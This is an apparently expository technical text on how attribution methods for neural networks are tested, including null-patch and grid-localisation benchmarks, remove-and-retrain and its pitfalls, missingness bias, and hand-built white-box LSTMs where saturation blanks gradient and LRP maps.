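
The penalty has two terms because a null feature must not affect the output whichever other features are present, and here the one other patch can be present or absent. A map that explains the output for class a should then assign zero attribution to the null patch.

Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images and measured the share of total attribution that fell on the null patch, so lower is better. The methods they tested included extremal perturbation, IBA and DeepSHAP. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the output. IBA adds noise to internal features and keeps those needed for the output. DeepSHAP passes differences from a baseline back through the layers.

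| Method | Score on the null patch |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| IBA | 0.211 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

A simple share of non-negative scores could not exceed 1, so the numbers are safer to read as a ranking than as percentages. Removing the null patches, which should have made no difference, still changed the output by about 7% on average, so a small nonzero score for these patches may be correct.

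The optimisation also made the patch irrelevant only as a whole, so pixels inside it may still push the output in opposite directions. For example, in the model x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), blanking both features leaves the output at 0, but each feature affects the output, and the gradient (1, −1) describes those effects correctly. This could explain some of the poor results for gradient-based methods.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoided both problems by disconnecting each output from all but one part of the input. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers, and gave each its own classification head. The output for the top-left photograph then doesn't depend on the other three, so any credit its attribution map gives them is an error. In an ordinary grid, a dog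 in the bottom right might raise the score for the dog in the top left, so it would be unclear whether a map that highlights both is wrong.

Their localisation score is the positive attribution inside the correct cell divided by the total in the grid. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores ¼. They computed 2,000 maps per method on two networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The bottom-right photograph always belonged to the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

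The ranking of the methods changed. The gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation localised almost perfectly, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected cell can't affect the output. Grad-CAM, one of the best methods on the null patches, gave credit to both copies of the class.

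Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging. Suppose one pattern detector responds with strength 3 to the dogs in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two cells. The output has a gradient of 1 with respect to the top-left response and 0 with respect to the others. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells, which gives ¼, and multiplies every response by this average. Both dogs then get 0.75, and the localisation score is ½. Layer-CAM, a related method that skips the averaging, did not have this error.

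RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results, also scored badly. If a disconnected pixel happens to stay visible in the same runs as an important pixel, RISE gives it some of the important pixel's attribution, and the 1,000 runs used here were too few to average this out.

Rao and colleagues can show that credit assigned to a disconnected cell is wrong, but they can't check the scores inside the connected cell. Guided backpropagation did well on the grids, although it can't represent negative influence.

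### A zero from blanking one feature

A disconnected feature never affects the output, but a feature that has no effect in a single blanking experiment may still matter in other circumstances. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) adds two features and caps the sum at 1. At the input (1, 1), either feature alone is enough to reach the cap, so blanking one leaves the output unchanged, while blanking both reduces it to 0.

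The gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0), because the sum is 2 and small changes leave it above the cap. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the sum along the line is 2α, which reaches the cap at α = ½. The gradient is (1, 1) on the first half of the line and (0, 0) on the second, so the scores are (½, ½).

| Blanked features | Output | Change | Sum of their occlusion scores | Sum of their integrated-gradients scores |
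|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion matches the first two rows and integrated gradients matches the last. No map can match all three, since two scores of zero can't add up to 1. Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 are therefore incompatible for this function, and some low Sensitivity-n scores on real networks may come from such conflicts rather than from bad methods.

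So a zero from single-feature blanking does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. Here, x₁ is not a null feature under the definition Khakzar and colleagues use, because adding it to a blank input raises the output from 0 to 1. To prove that a feature is null, a tester would have to compare the outputs with and without it for every subset of the other features. That takes 512 comparisons for 10 features and 2⁷⁸³ for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. Rao and colleagues didn't need these comparisons because they knew how the network was wired.

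The XRAI check doesn't distinguish (0, 0) from (½, ½) either. When Δy = 0, the inequality only requires a score of at least 0, so both pass.

Which map is better depends on what the user wants to know. A score of 0 for x₁ is right if the user wants to know whether losing x₁ alone would change the answer. For explaining where the output of 1 came from, (½, ½) is a sensible division, while (0, 0) leaves the output unexplained. Integrated gradients gives (½, ½) only because its line passes through a region far from the input, where the function still has a slope. This makes it harder to accept Kapishnikov and colleagues' general demand that the function's behavior far from the input should not affect the scores.

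Khakzar and colleagues also built this situation in a real network, with two patches that each produced the full output alone. They measured the correlation between the credit given to the two patches across images. Extremal perturbation, the best method on null patches, scored −0.680 because it looks for the smallest sufficient region, so it keeps one patch and drops the other. Guided backpropagation had the highest correlation, 0.703, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against praising it for this because it also credits null patches.

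### Blanked inputs are unlike the training data

All the blanking tests above that run a model on altered inputs share a difficulty. A photograph with a black square in it is unlike anything in a normal training set, so if the output changes, the cause may be either the loss of what was under the square or the unfamiliarity of the image.

Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify each feature's contribution for any input, natural or not. This works as a defense of their own test, which uses only noise images and concerns only the function that the network computes. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know why a network recognised a dog. The difference f(x) − f(x with a black square) correctly measures how the network's output changes, but the change may be due to the black square itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

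Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unmodified ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. New networks that they trained from scratch on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network had failed because it had never seen such images.

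### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this experiment into a benchmark for attribution methods, called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring fraction of pixels (from 10% to 90%) with the average color.
3. Train a new network from random initial weights on the modified training set.
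4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test set, and average over five training runs.

The larger the fall in accuracy, the better the method is supposed to be at finding informative pixels. Two controls, random selection and an edge detector, choose pixels without using the network.

In the 2018 results, removing the pixels chosen by three standard methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels on all three image collections. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did no better. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller replication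 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. When integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

The main reply is that ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, while the maps describe the original one. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines with an image generator, treats a ROAR score as evidence more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model. Suppose features x₁ and x₂ are exact copies and a network uses only x₁. A correct map gives all the credit to x₁. But after the tester removes x₁, a retrained network uses x₂ instead and is just as accurate, which makes the correct map look worthless.

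Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks differ from the original and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. They therefore remove more and more pixels, so that accuracy eventually collapses once the last copy of a feature is removed. This shows that copies exist, but not which copy the original network used.

Hooker and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with artificial data. They generated 16 features, of which 4 carried information about the label, and removed them in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone. They conclude that only ROAR, the test with retraining, showed that the ranking was bad.

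The formula for the data suggests a different reading. Every feature also contains a multiple of one shared noise term, and a linear model fitted to all 16 features uses the uninformative ones to subtract that noise. The original model therefore did depend on them, even though they contain no information about the label. The test without retraining correctly showed which features the model used, while ROAR correctly showed which ones are informative about the label.

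A newer objection concerns the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo compared two ways to remove pixels at random from photographs of birds. One deletes scattered pixels and the other deletes a single rectangle. Neither method uses the network, so neither should do well on a test of attribution.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
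|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Maps whose high scores form solid blocks do better on ROAR, because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbors but can't reconstruct a whole missing bird.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, and it may destroy some. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. For ROAD, a variant of ROAR with a different removal procedure, the counts were 78 and 76. The direction is very consistent, although many of the differences were small and the counts overstate the independent evidence, because the 81 comparisons share datasets and networks.

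They also give an example in which a map that doesn't depend on the model scores better than one that describes it. The input is two coin flips, and the label is the first coin. A map that always ranks the first coin highest gets a perfect ROAR result for any model, including one that uses only the second coin.

These findings cast doubt on the 2018 ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread over the image. They left the reason for future work. The solid shape of the removed areas could explain part of the two methods' advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspected something similar in 2021. When they smoothed their own method's maps, its ROAR result rose to the level of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation. A fair random control should probably remove areas as blocky as those the tested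 method removes.

### Missingness bias

Retraining a network for every method and every removal level takes a lot of computation. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, looked for a way to remove parts of an image without retraining. They use "missingness bias" to mean the errors a network makes because of whatever replaces the missing part.

In one experiment, researchers blacked out 16 × 16 patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. As the number of black patches grew, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predicted class changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

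This bias makes attribution methods that rely on blanking unreliable. Jain and colleagues examined LIME, which blanks regions of the image in many combinations and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. They ran it with eight blank colors and compared the top-scoring regions for all 28 pairs of colors. For the ResNet-50, the agreement was hardly better than between random maps.

It also makes the usual test of such maps unreliable. In that test, the tester blanks the top-scoring regions and counts how often the prediction flips. Jain and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 with its own LIME maps, LIME maps from a separately trained network of the same design, LIME maps from a different type of network, and random maps. All four flipped the predictions at about the same rate. A tester who had tried only the ResNet-50's own maps would have seen many flips and might have concluded that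 the maps were good.

Their alternative is a vision transformer, which receives an image as a set of tokens, one for each patch and its position. The tester can remove a patch by leaving out its token, without putting anything in its place. The transformer kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image gone, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. In the flipping test, the transformer's own LIME maps beat the other three.

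This does not help with convolutional networks, which can't process an image with parts missing. For these, Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with a random half of the patches blacked out, which greatly reduced the flipping. Unlike ROAR, this approach needs only one retraining to test all attribution methods, and the tester can compute the maps on the same network that the test uses. But the maps then explain the retrained network, so a user who has already deployed the original still has no explanation of it.

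Stable predictions don't prove that the dropped patches are neutral, since a network that used little of its input would be just as stable. The comparison of LIME maps is stronger evidence because it shows that the choice of patches made a difference.

### Replacements in work from 2026

One current approach uses less strange replacements. In their image tests, Murphy and Shrestha replace pixels with those from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph instead of blacking them out. For tables of data, their feature-ablation baseline draws each replacement from the feature's values in the training set. Each value is realistic, but the combination may not be. For example, a January date can end up with a July temperature.

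The choice of replacement and scoring rule can still determine which method scores highest. Murphy and Shrestha rank the pixels of each image, then restore them in that order to a blurred copy and remove them in that order from the original. A method's score is the difference between the two output curves. When they ranked pixels by the size of their attribution scores on the ResNet-50, Blur-IG came first with 0.199 and Reveal-IG got 0.196. When they counted only positive attribution scores, Reveal-IG got 0.234 and Blur-IG 0.085. Blur-IG builds its maps by gradually sharpening a blurred image, so a test that starts from a blurred image may suit it. Murphy and Shrestha point out a similar overlap in their tests on tables, where methods that compute scores by replacing features do well on tests that replace features.

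The other approach is to train the model on missing inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by a special mask token. Each input token's score comes from occlusion with this same mask token, which the model has seen throughout its training.

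Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model, set two conditions for a faithful score. The score must predict the effect of an intervention on the input to within a stated tolerance, and training must have covered that kind of intervention. Masking a token in Steerling-8B meets the training condition by design, but blacking out part of a photograph for an ordinary ResNet-50 does not. The approach only works for models whose developers planned for it, so it can't make the attribution maps of existing networks faithful.

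Masking parts of an input does not remove the problem of saturation. If a prompt contains the same fact twice and the model needs only one copy, masking either copy leaves the output almost unchanged. Both copies then get scores near zero unless the tester also masks them together. The same happens with the two features of min(1, x₁ + x₂) when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

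## Changing the stack size of a network with hand-set weights

Rao and colleagues had wired their network themselves, so they knew which photographs could affect an output, but they did not know how the network used the relevant photograph to produce it. A tester can know both by setting every weight by hand, as Hao (2020) did for four small "white-box" networks in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. Each network solves a puzzle about strings of symbols by a known procedure, so Hao could say in advance which symbols deserve credit.

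The builder of a white-box network can set some constants, such as the number of brackets the network can store, to many different values without changing the network's answers. If the attribution map changes when only such a constant changes and the answers stay the same, the difference comes from the construction. This check is hard to arrange with a trained model.

Hao tested five methods: occlusion, the gradient (which Hao calls saliency), gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. Occlusion and integrated gradients used a baseline of zero.

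### LSTMs and the bracket task

The networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory between symbols. At step t, an LSTM first updates its memory:

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

It then uses the new memory to compute h:

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t))

The cell state c is the memory, a list of numbers, and g holds the new values to write into it. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current symbol and the previous h. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much of g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state h. The next step and the final answer both use h. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network receives each symbol as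 a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that symbol's place and zeros elsewhere.

In the bracket task, the input is the beginning of a balanced string of round and square brackets, and the network must name the next valid closing bracket. For `( [ ( ( )` the answer is `)`, because the last unclosed bracket is the third symbol, which is round. If every bracket is closed, the answer is "None". Hao expects the last unclosed bracket to get the score with the largest magnitude.

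### A stack of size four in nine units

The network keeps the unclosed brackets in a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its top. An opening bracket goes on top, and a closing bracket removes the top item. The stack size k is the largest number of brackets that the stack can hold, and the cell state needs 2k + 1 units:

- The first k − 1 units hold the items below the top, with 1 for `(`, −1 for `[` and 0 for an empty place.
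- Unit k holds the top item in the same code.
- The next k units hold the height of the stack, as a row of ones followed by zeros.
- The last unit is 1 if the stack is empty and 0 otherwise.

Two formulas determine the new top item:

g_k(t) = tanh(m × u(t))

u(t) = 2^k × α(t) + Σ 2^(j−1) × h_j(t−1), summed over j = 1, …, k − 1

Here α(t) is 1 if the current symbol is `(`, −1 if it is `[` and 0 if it is a closing bracket. The value h_j(t−1) comes from the lower item in place j at the previous step. With the output gate open, it is about 0.76 for `(` and −0.76 for `[`, since tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. The constant m is a large positive number that saturates tanh, so g_k is very close to 1 or −1.

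The terms in u are weighted by powers of two, so the highest nonzero term determines the top item. With k = 4, a new opening bracket contributes 16 or −16 to u, while the three lower items together contribute at most 0.76 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 5.3. The new bracket therefore always becomes the top item. When the symbol is a closing bracket, α is 0, and the highest of the lower items moves up because it outweighs all those beneath it.

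Hao gives the cell state at the end of `( [ ( ( )` for k = 4, which is the last row below. The earlier rows follow from the rules.

| Symbol | u | Lower items (units 1–3) | Top (unit 4) | Height (units 5–8) | Empty (unit 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 16 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| `[` | −16 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 16.76 | 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 15.24 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
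| `)` | 2.28 | 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

At the final `)`, u is 0.76 × (1 − 2 + 4) = 2.28. This is positive, so the new top item is `(` and the network outputs `)`.

### Stack size in the gradient

The slope of the top unit with respect to a new opening bracket is

∂g_k/∂α = m × 2^k × (1 − tanh²(m × u))

A larger k raises the factor 2^k in front, but it also raises u, which moves tanh further into its flat region, and this second effect is much stronger. For the first bracket of a string, u has magnitude 2^k. Even with m = 1, which is too small for a working network, the slope is 0.0054 at k = 2, 0.0000036 at k = 3 and about 8 × 10⁻¹³ at k = 4.

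The gradient also vanishes along the path back to earlier brackets. At a closing bracket, the slope with respect to lower item j is m × 2^(j−1) × (1 − tanh²(m × u)), which does not contain k explicitly. Whenever an item remains to move up, u is at least 0.76 in magnitude. With m = 50, the value Hao used for two of the other networks, m × u is at least 38. Single-precision arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, so the computed slope is exactly zero.

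Hao found that the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave every symbol in the bracket maps a score of zero. A test that changed the stack size would therefore compare one blank map with another, and the methods would pass without having explained anything.

Integrated gradients should handle saturation, and completeness rules out an all-zero map whenever the output differs from its value at the baseline. With the all-zero baseline, α is 0 at every step and no bracket reaches the top unit, so the score for `)` should differ from its value on a real string. Hao attributes the blank maps to saturation. More precisely, the error probably comes from replacing the integral with a sum in code.

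Consider the top unit alone as the first `(` goes from strength 0 to strength 1. At strength s, the unit holds tanh(m × 2^k × s). With m = 50 and k = 4, nearly all of the rise happens in the first 0.4% of the line, and each extra place in the stack halves that stretch. The exact integral is 1 for every k. A sum over 50 points, each in the middle of an equal section of the line, gives something else:

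| Stack size k | Units in the network | Exact score | Score from 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.000007 |

In Hao's maps, a symbol appears as zero if its score is within 0.00001 of zero, so the last row would look blank. More points near the baseline would fix this unit.

### Stack size in the LRP scores

LRP doesn't use the slope of tanh, so saturation affects it differently. Hao used this rule:

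r_i = Σ_j r_j × (W_ji × a_i) / (z_j + sign(z_j) × ε)

The number r_j is the relevance that unit j has already received, and r_i is the relevance that unit i receives from all the units j that it feeds. W_ji is the weight from i to j, a_i is the output of unit i, and z_j is the total input to unit j. The stabiliser ε = 0.001 keeps the divisor away from zero. Hao treats the gates as fixed multipliers, so all the relevance goes to the values they let through.

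For the top unit, z is m × u, and every contribution to it contains the same factor m, so m cancels from the shares apart from the tiny effect of ε. At the final `)` of the example, the lower items contribute 0.76, −1.52 and 3.05 to a total of 2.28, which gives shares of ⅓ for the first symbol, −⅔ for the second and 4/3 for the third. The matching bracket gets the largest share, as it should. Stack size doesn't affect these shares, because α is 0 and the term with 2^k drops out.

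The stack size k does affect the shares when the string ends with an opening bracket. If the example stopped after its fourth symbol, the shares at k = 4 would be 1.05 for the fourth symbol, 0 for the third, −0.10 for the second and 0.05 for the first. At k = 8 they would be 1.003, 0, −0.006 and 0.003. These differences would be too small to notice in a heatmap.

The published maps fit this arithmetic. When the matching bracket is not the last symbol, LRP highlights it most strongly and gives the other unclosed brackets progressively smaller scores, which are negative for brackets of the opposite type. For the answer "None", LRP gives opening brackets negative scores because they switch off the "empty" unit. Occlusion was unreliable. In `( [ [ ( [`, for instance, it missed the matching bracket.

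However, LRP can exaggerate relevance. If the lower items are `[ [ [ (`, their contributions are in the proportion −1, −2, −4 and 8. These numbers add up to 1, so they are also the shares, and the matching bracket gets eight times the relevance that arrived. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) describe the same danger in a related rule, LRP-γ, where negative contributions can bring the divisor close to zero. They also prove limits on the scores of LRP-β, which divides the positive and negative contributions by separate totals. These limits do not depend on the size of the weights.

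### Does a changed map break implementation invariance?

Networks with stack sizes 4 and 6 give the same answers on every string that never has more than four brackets open. Both store the same items, and the larger network's two extra places stay empty. If their attribution maps for such a string differ, the difference must reflect how Hao's construction computes the answers rather than the answers themselves. The comparison doesn't work on deeper strings, because the smaller network runs out of room.

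Even so, a difference in attributions would not violate implementation invariance. That axiom applies only to networks with equal outputs for all inputs, including vectors that don't represent a symbol, and these two networks agree only on valid one-hot vectors. For example, if the input is the one-hot vector for `(` multiplied by 0.001 and m = 50, the top unit holds tanh(0.8) = 0.66 in the network with k = 4 and tanh(3.2) = 0.997 in the one with k = 6. Integrated gradients uses such points between the baseline and the input. Occlusion also uses an invalid input, because it replaces a symbol with a vector of zeros.

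This defense is correct, but it won't satisfy someone who only gives the network brackets. For that user the two networks are interchangeable, and a difference between their maps depends on how they behave on inputs that never occur. The user might reasonably want a stricter rule, under which networks that agree on every input that can occur get the same map. A method that evaluates the network between symbols can't guarantee this.

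Hao did not publish an experiment that varies the stack size, so the effects of k given here are calculations from the formulas. Hao doesn't state which k was used for the bracket maps, but it must have been at least 5 because one of the strings has five open brackets. Hao's published experiments vary two other constants, in simpler networks.

### A counter that returns to zero

In the counting task, the network decides whether a string of a's and b's has more a's than b's, which takes only one unit. Each a adds v to the counter and each b subtracts v, where v = tanh(u). Hao now sets u to a constant 0.5, so v is about 0.46. The score for "True" is the tanh of the counter, and the score for "False" is fixed at tanh(v)/2. Hao expects a's and b's to get attribution scores of roughly equal magnitude and opposite sign.

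The formulas give these scores for "True" on the string abb:

| Method | a | first b | second b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.30 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | −0.43 |

The gradient times input and integrated gradients maps for this task match the expectation. According to Hao, no other maps in the study fully matched it.

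The gradient scores are zero because Hao adds up the scores of the two entries in each symbol's one-hot vector. At every step, the slope is 0.32 for the "a" entry and −0.32 for the "b" entry, so the two cancel. Using only the entry for the symbol present would give 0.32 for the a and −0.32 for each b.

LRP has a more serious problem. The counter goes from 0.46 to 0 and then to −0.46. At the last step, the old counter value contributed 0 to the total, so LRP gives it no relevance. The a and the first b therefore get no relevance either, although each moved the counter as far as the second b did. In Hao's maps, LRP likewise gives zero relevance to all of aaabbb and to the first four symbols of aabbb.

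The counter returns to exactly zero only because of rounding. The gates have the value of the sigmoid function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). At m = 50 this is about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1, so the computer stores it as 1 and the counter loses nothing between the a and the b. Hao suspected that the exact zero was the cause and lowered m to test this. When the gates are slightly below 1, the counter loses a little of its value at each step, so a small remainder c is left after equal numbers of a's and b's.

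The LRP rule shows what should happen next. The relevance that arrives at this point is proportional to c, and the rule divides it by c plus or minus ε. What passes through to the earlier symbols is multiplied by

|c| / (|c| + ε)

If |c| is much larger than 0.001, the factor is close to 1 and the earlier symbols receive nearly their full share. If |c| is much smaller, the factor is close to |c|/0.001, and if c is exactly zero, they receive nothing. Without ε, a tiny nonzero c would cancel out, but a c of exactly zero would lead to 0/0.

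### Accuracy and blank heatmaps

Hao generated 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced prefix, meaning an opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. The last column below is the factor |c|/(|c| + 0.001), calculated from Hao's average values of c.

| m | σ(m) | Average c at balance | Accuracy | Blank | Relevance that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −8.74 × 10⁻³ | 90.1% | 0.2% | 90% |
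| 5 | 0.993 | −3.48 × 10⁻³ | 96.1% | 2.2% | 78% |
| 6 | 0.998 | −1.32 × 10⁻³ | 99.8% | 6.5% | 57% |
| 7 | 0.999 | −4.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 100.0% | 22.0% | 33% |
| 8 | 1.000 | −1.81 × 10⁻⁴ | 100.0% | 42.1% | 15% |
| 9 | 1.000 | −6.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 100.0% | 69.9% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.000 | −2.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 100.0% | 92.3% | 2% |
| 11 | 1.000 | −9.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 100.0% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 12 | 1.000 | −3.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

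"Accuracy" is the share of the 1,000 strings that the network classifies correctly, and does not measure the quality of the heatmaps. "Blank" is the percentage of strings whose balanced prefixes got LRP scores of zero. The term describes the heatmaps, since all the inputs are ordinary strings. Symbols after the prefix can still have nonzero scores, as the last b of aabbb does, so some "blank" heatmaps are only partly blank.

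The calculated factor changes in the right direction but can't explain the blank rates by itself, because 0.3% of a score is not zero. Each return to balance multiplies the scores of a string's earliest symbols by the factor again, so two returns at m = 12 leave about 0.001%. The blank rates also depend on the cut-off below which a score counts as zero, which Hao does not give for this experiment.

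From m = 7 to m = 12, the blank rate rises from 22.0% to 99.8% while accuracy stays at 100.0%. The network's answers to the test strings don't change over this range, so the maps disappear because of the implementation. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 7 to 12. At m = 4 almost no maps are blank, but the network gets about one string in ten wrong, and a faithful map for one of those strings would have to explain a mistake.

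A low blank rate also doesn't show that the maps are right. LRP would have a blank rate of 0% even if it gave all its relevance to the wrong symbols. Users can at least see that something has failed when a map is empty, but they may mistake a wrong map for an explanation. Some empty maps are also correct. The score for "False" is a constant in this network, so no symbol can affect it, and all five methods correctly return zeros for it. To judge LRP here, a tester would also need to know how many of the non-blank maps had the expected pattern, which neither rate measures.

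Switching to LRP-β would not restore the missing scores. It avoids dividing by sums whose terms cancel, but like the rule Hao used, it assigns relevance in proportion to each contribution, so a counter at zero, which contributes nothing, still gets no relevance.

### Two networks with the same answers

Networks with different stack sizes give the same answers only up to a certain depth. For another task, Hao built two quite different networks that give the same answer for every string. The task is to decide whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains ab, bc, cd or dc as a subsequence, meaning that the two letters occur in that order but not necessarily side by side.

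One network uses seven counters. Four count the letters, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the pairs. The other network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to the symbols it reads. This network's forget gate clears the memory at every step, so only the current state and the latest symbol remain.

In the string aacb, the two a's and the b matter and the c doesn't. For the counter network, occlusion and gradient times input give the a's a score of 0 because either a is enough to form ab with the b. The same redundancy gave both features of min(1, x₁ + x₂) a zero at (1, 1). LRP also omits the a's, but because an a never raises the three counters that decide the answer. Hao counts this as a failure because the network does need an a. But LRP's map is arguably a fair description of which symbol raised the final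 score, so whether it failed depends partly on what the map is supposed to show.

The maps for the automaton are worse. The gradient, gradient times input and LRP give a nonzero score only to the last symbol, at least when they explain the predicted class. Integrated gradients shows no obvious pattern. Occlusion also looks erratic, but Hao found that it follows a rule. Replacing a symbol with zeros sets the hidden state to zero, which is also the automaton's starting state in this network, so the earlier symbols no longer affect the output. A symbol therefore gets a nonzero score exactly when the part of the string after it is classified differently from the whole string. In aacb, the remainder after the first a is acb, which still contains the subsequence ab, so the first a gets 0. Only b remains after the c, so the c gets a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant.

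Hao measured the difference with a deletion test on 100 random strings that contain at least one of the pairs. The tester deletes the highest-scoring symbol, recomputes the map and repeats until no pair is left. The result is the average percentage of the string deleted, with its standard deviation. A lower average is better. Deleting a symbol always leaves a valid input, unlike covering part of a photograph with a black square.

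| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 ± 3.8 | 42.7 ± 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 ± 7.6 | 94.9 ± 2.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 ± 12.2 | 52.6 ± 11.7 |
| LRP | 64.3 ± 12.7 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 ± 14.4 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |
| Random order | 96.1 ± 2.5 | 96.1 ± 2.5 |
| Gradient | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |

Integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result on the counter network but hardly beats a random order on the automaton. The goal of the test is the same for both networks because it depends only on the string. Users usually don't know which kind of computation their trained LSTM has learned, so a good result on one white-box network is weak evidence about their own network.

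### Nearly equal networks with different maps

In the other saturation experiment, Hao kept the counter network for subsequences and varied u, which sets the counter step v = tanh(u). The input was accb, which contains ab as a subsequence, so the right answer is "True". The table adds two calculated columns: the score for "False", which is tanh(v)/2, and the amount that an a at one-tenth of its normal strength would add to its counter.

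| u | v | Score for "True" | Score for "False" | Step for one-tenth of an a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.537 | 0.151 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.533 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.581 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.642 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

As u rises, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all shift credit from the a to the b. Gradient times input gives all zeros at u = 8, while integrated gradients still gives nonzero scores at u = 64, so saturation affects integrated gradients much less than gradient times input.

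Hao describes all eight networks as identical classifiers, but the first has a printed score of 0.151, which is below 0.25, so it would output "False". A change in the map between u = 0.6 and u = 0.7 may therefore reflect a change in behavior, and a fair comparison should leave out the first network.

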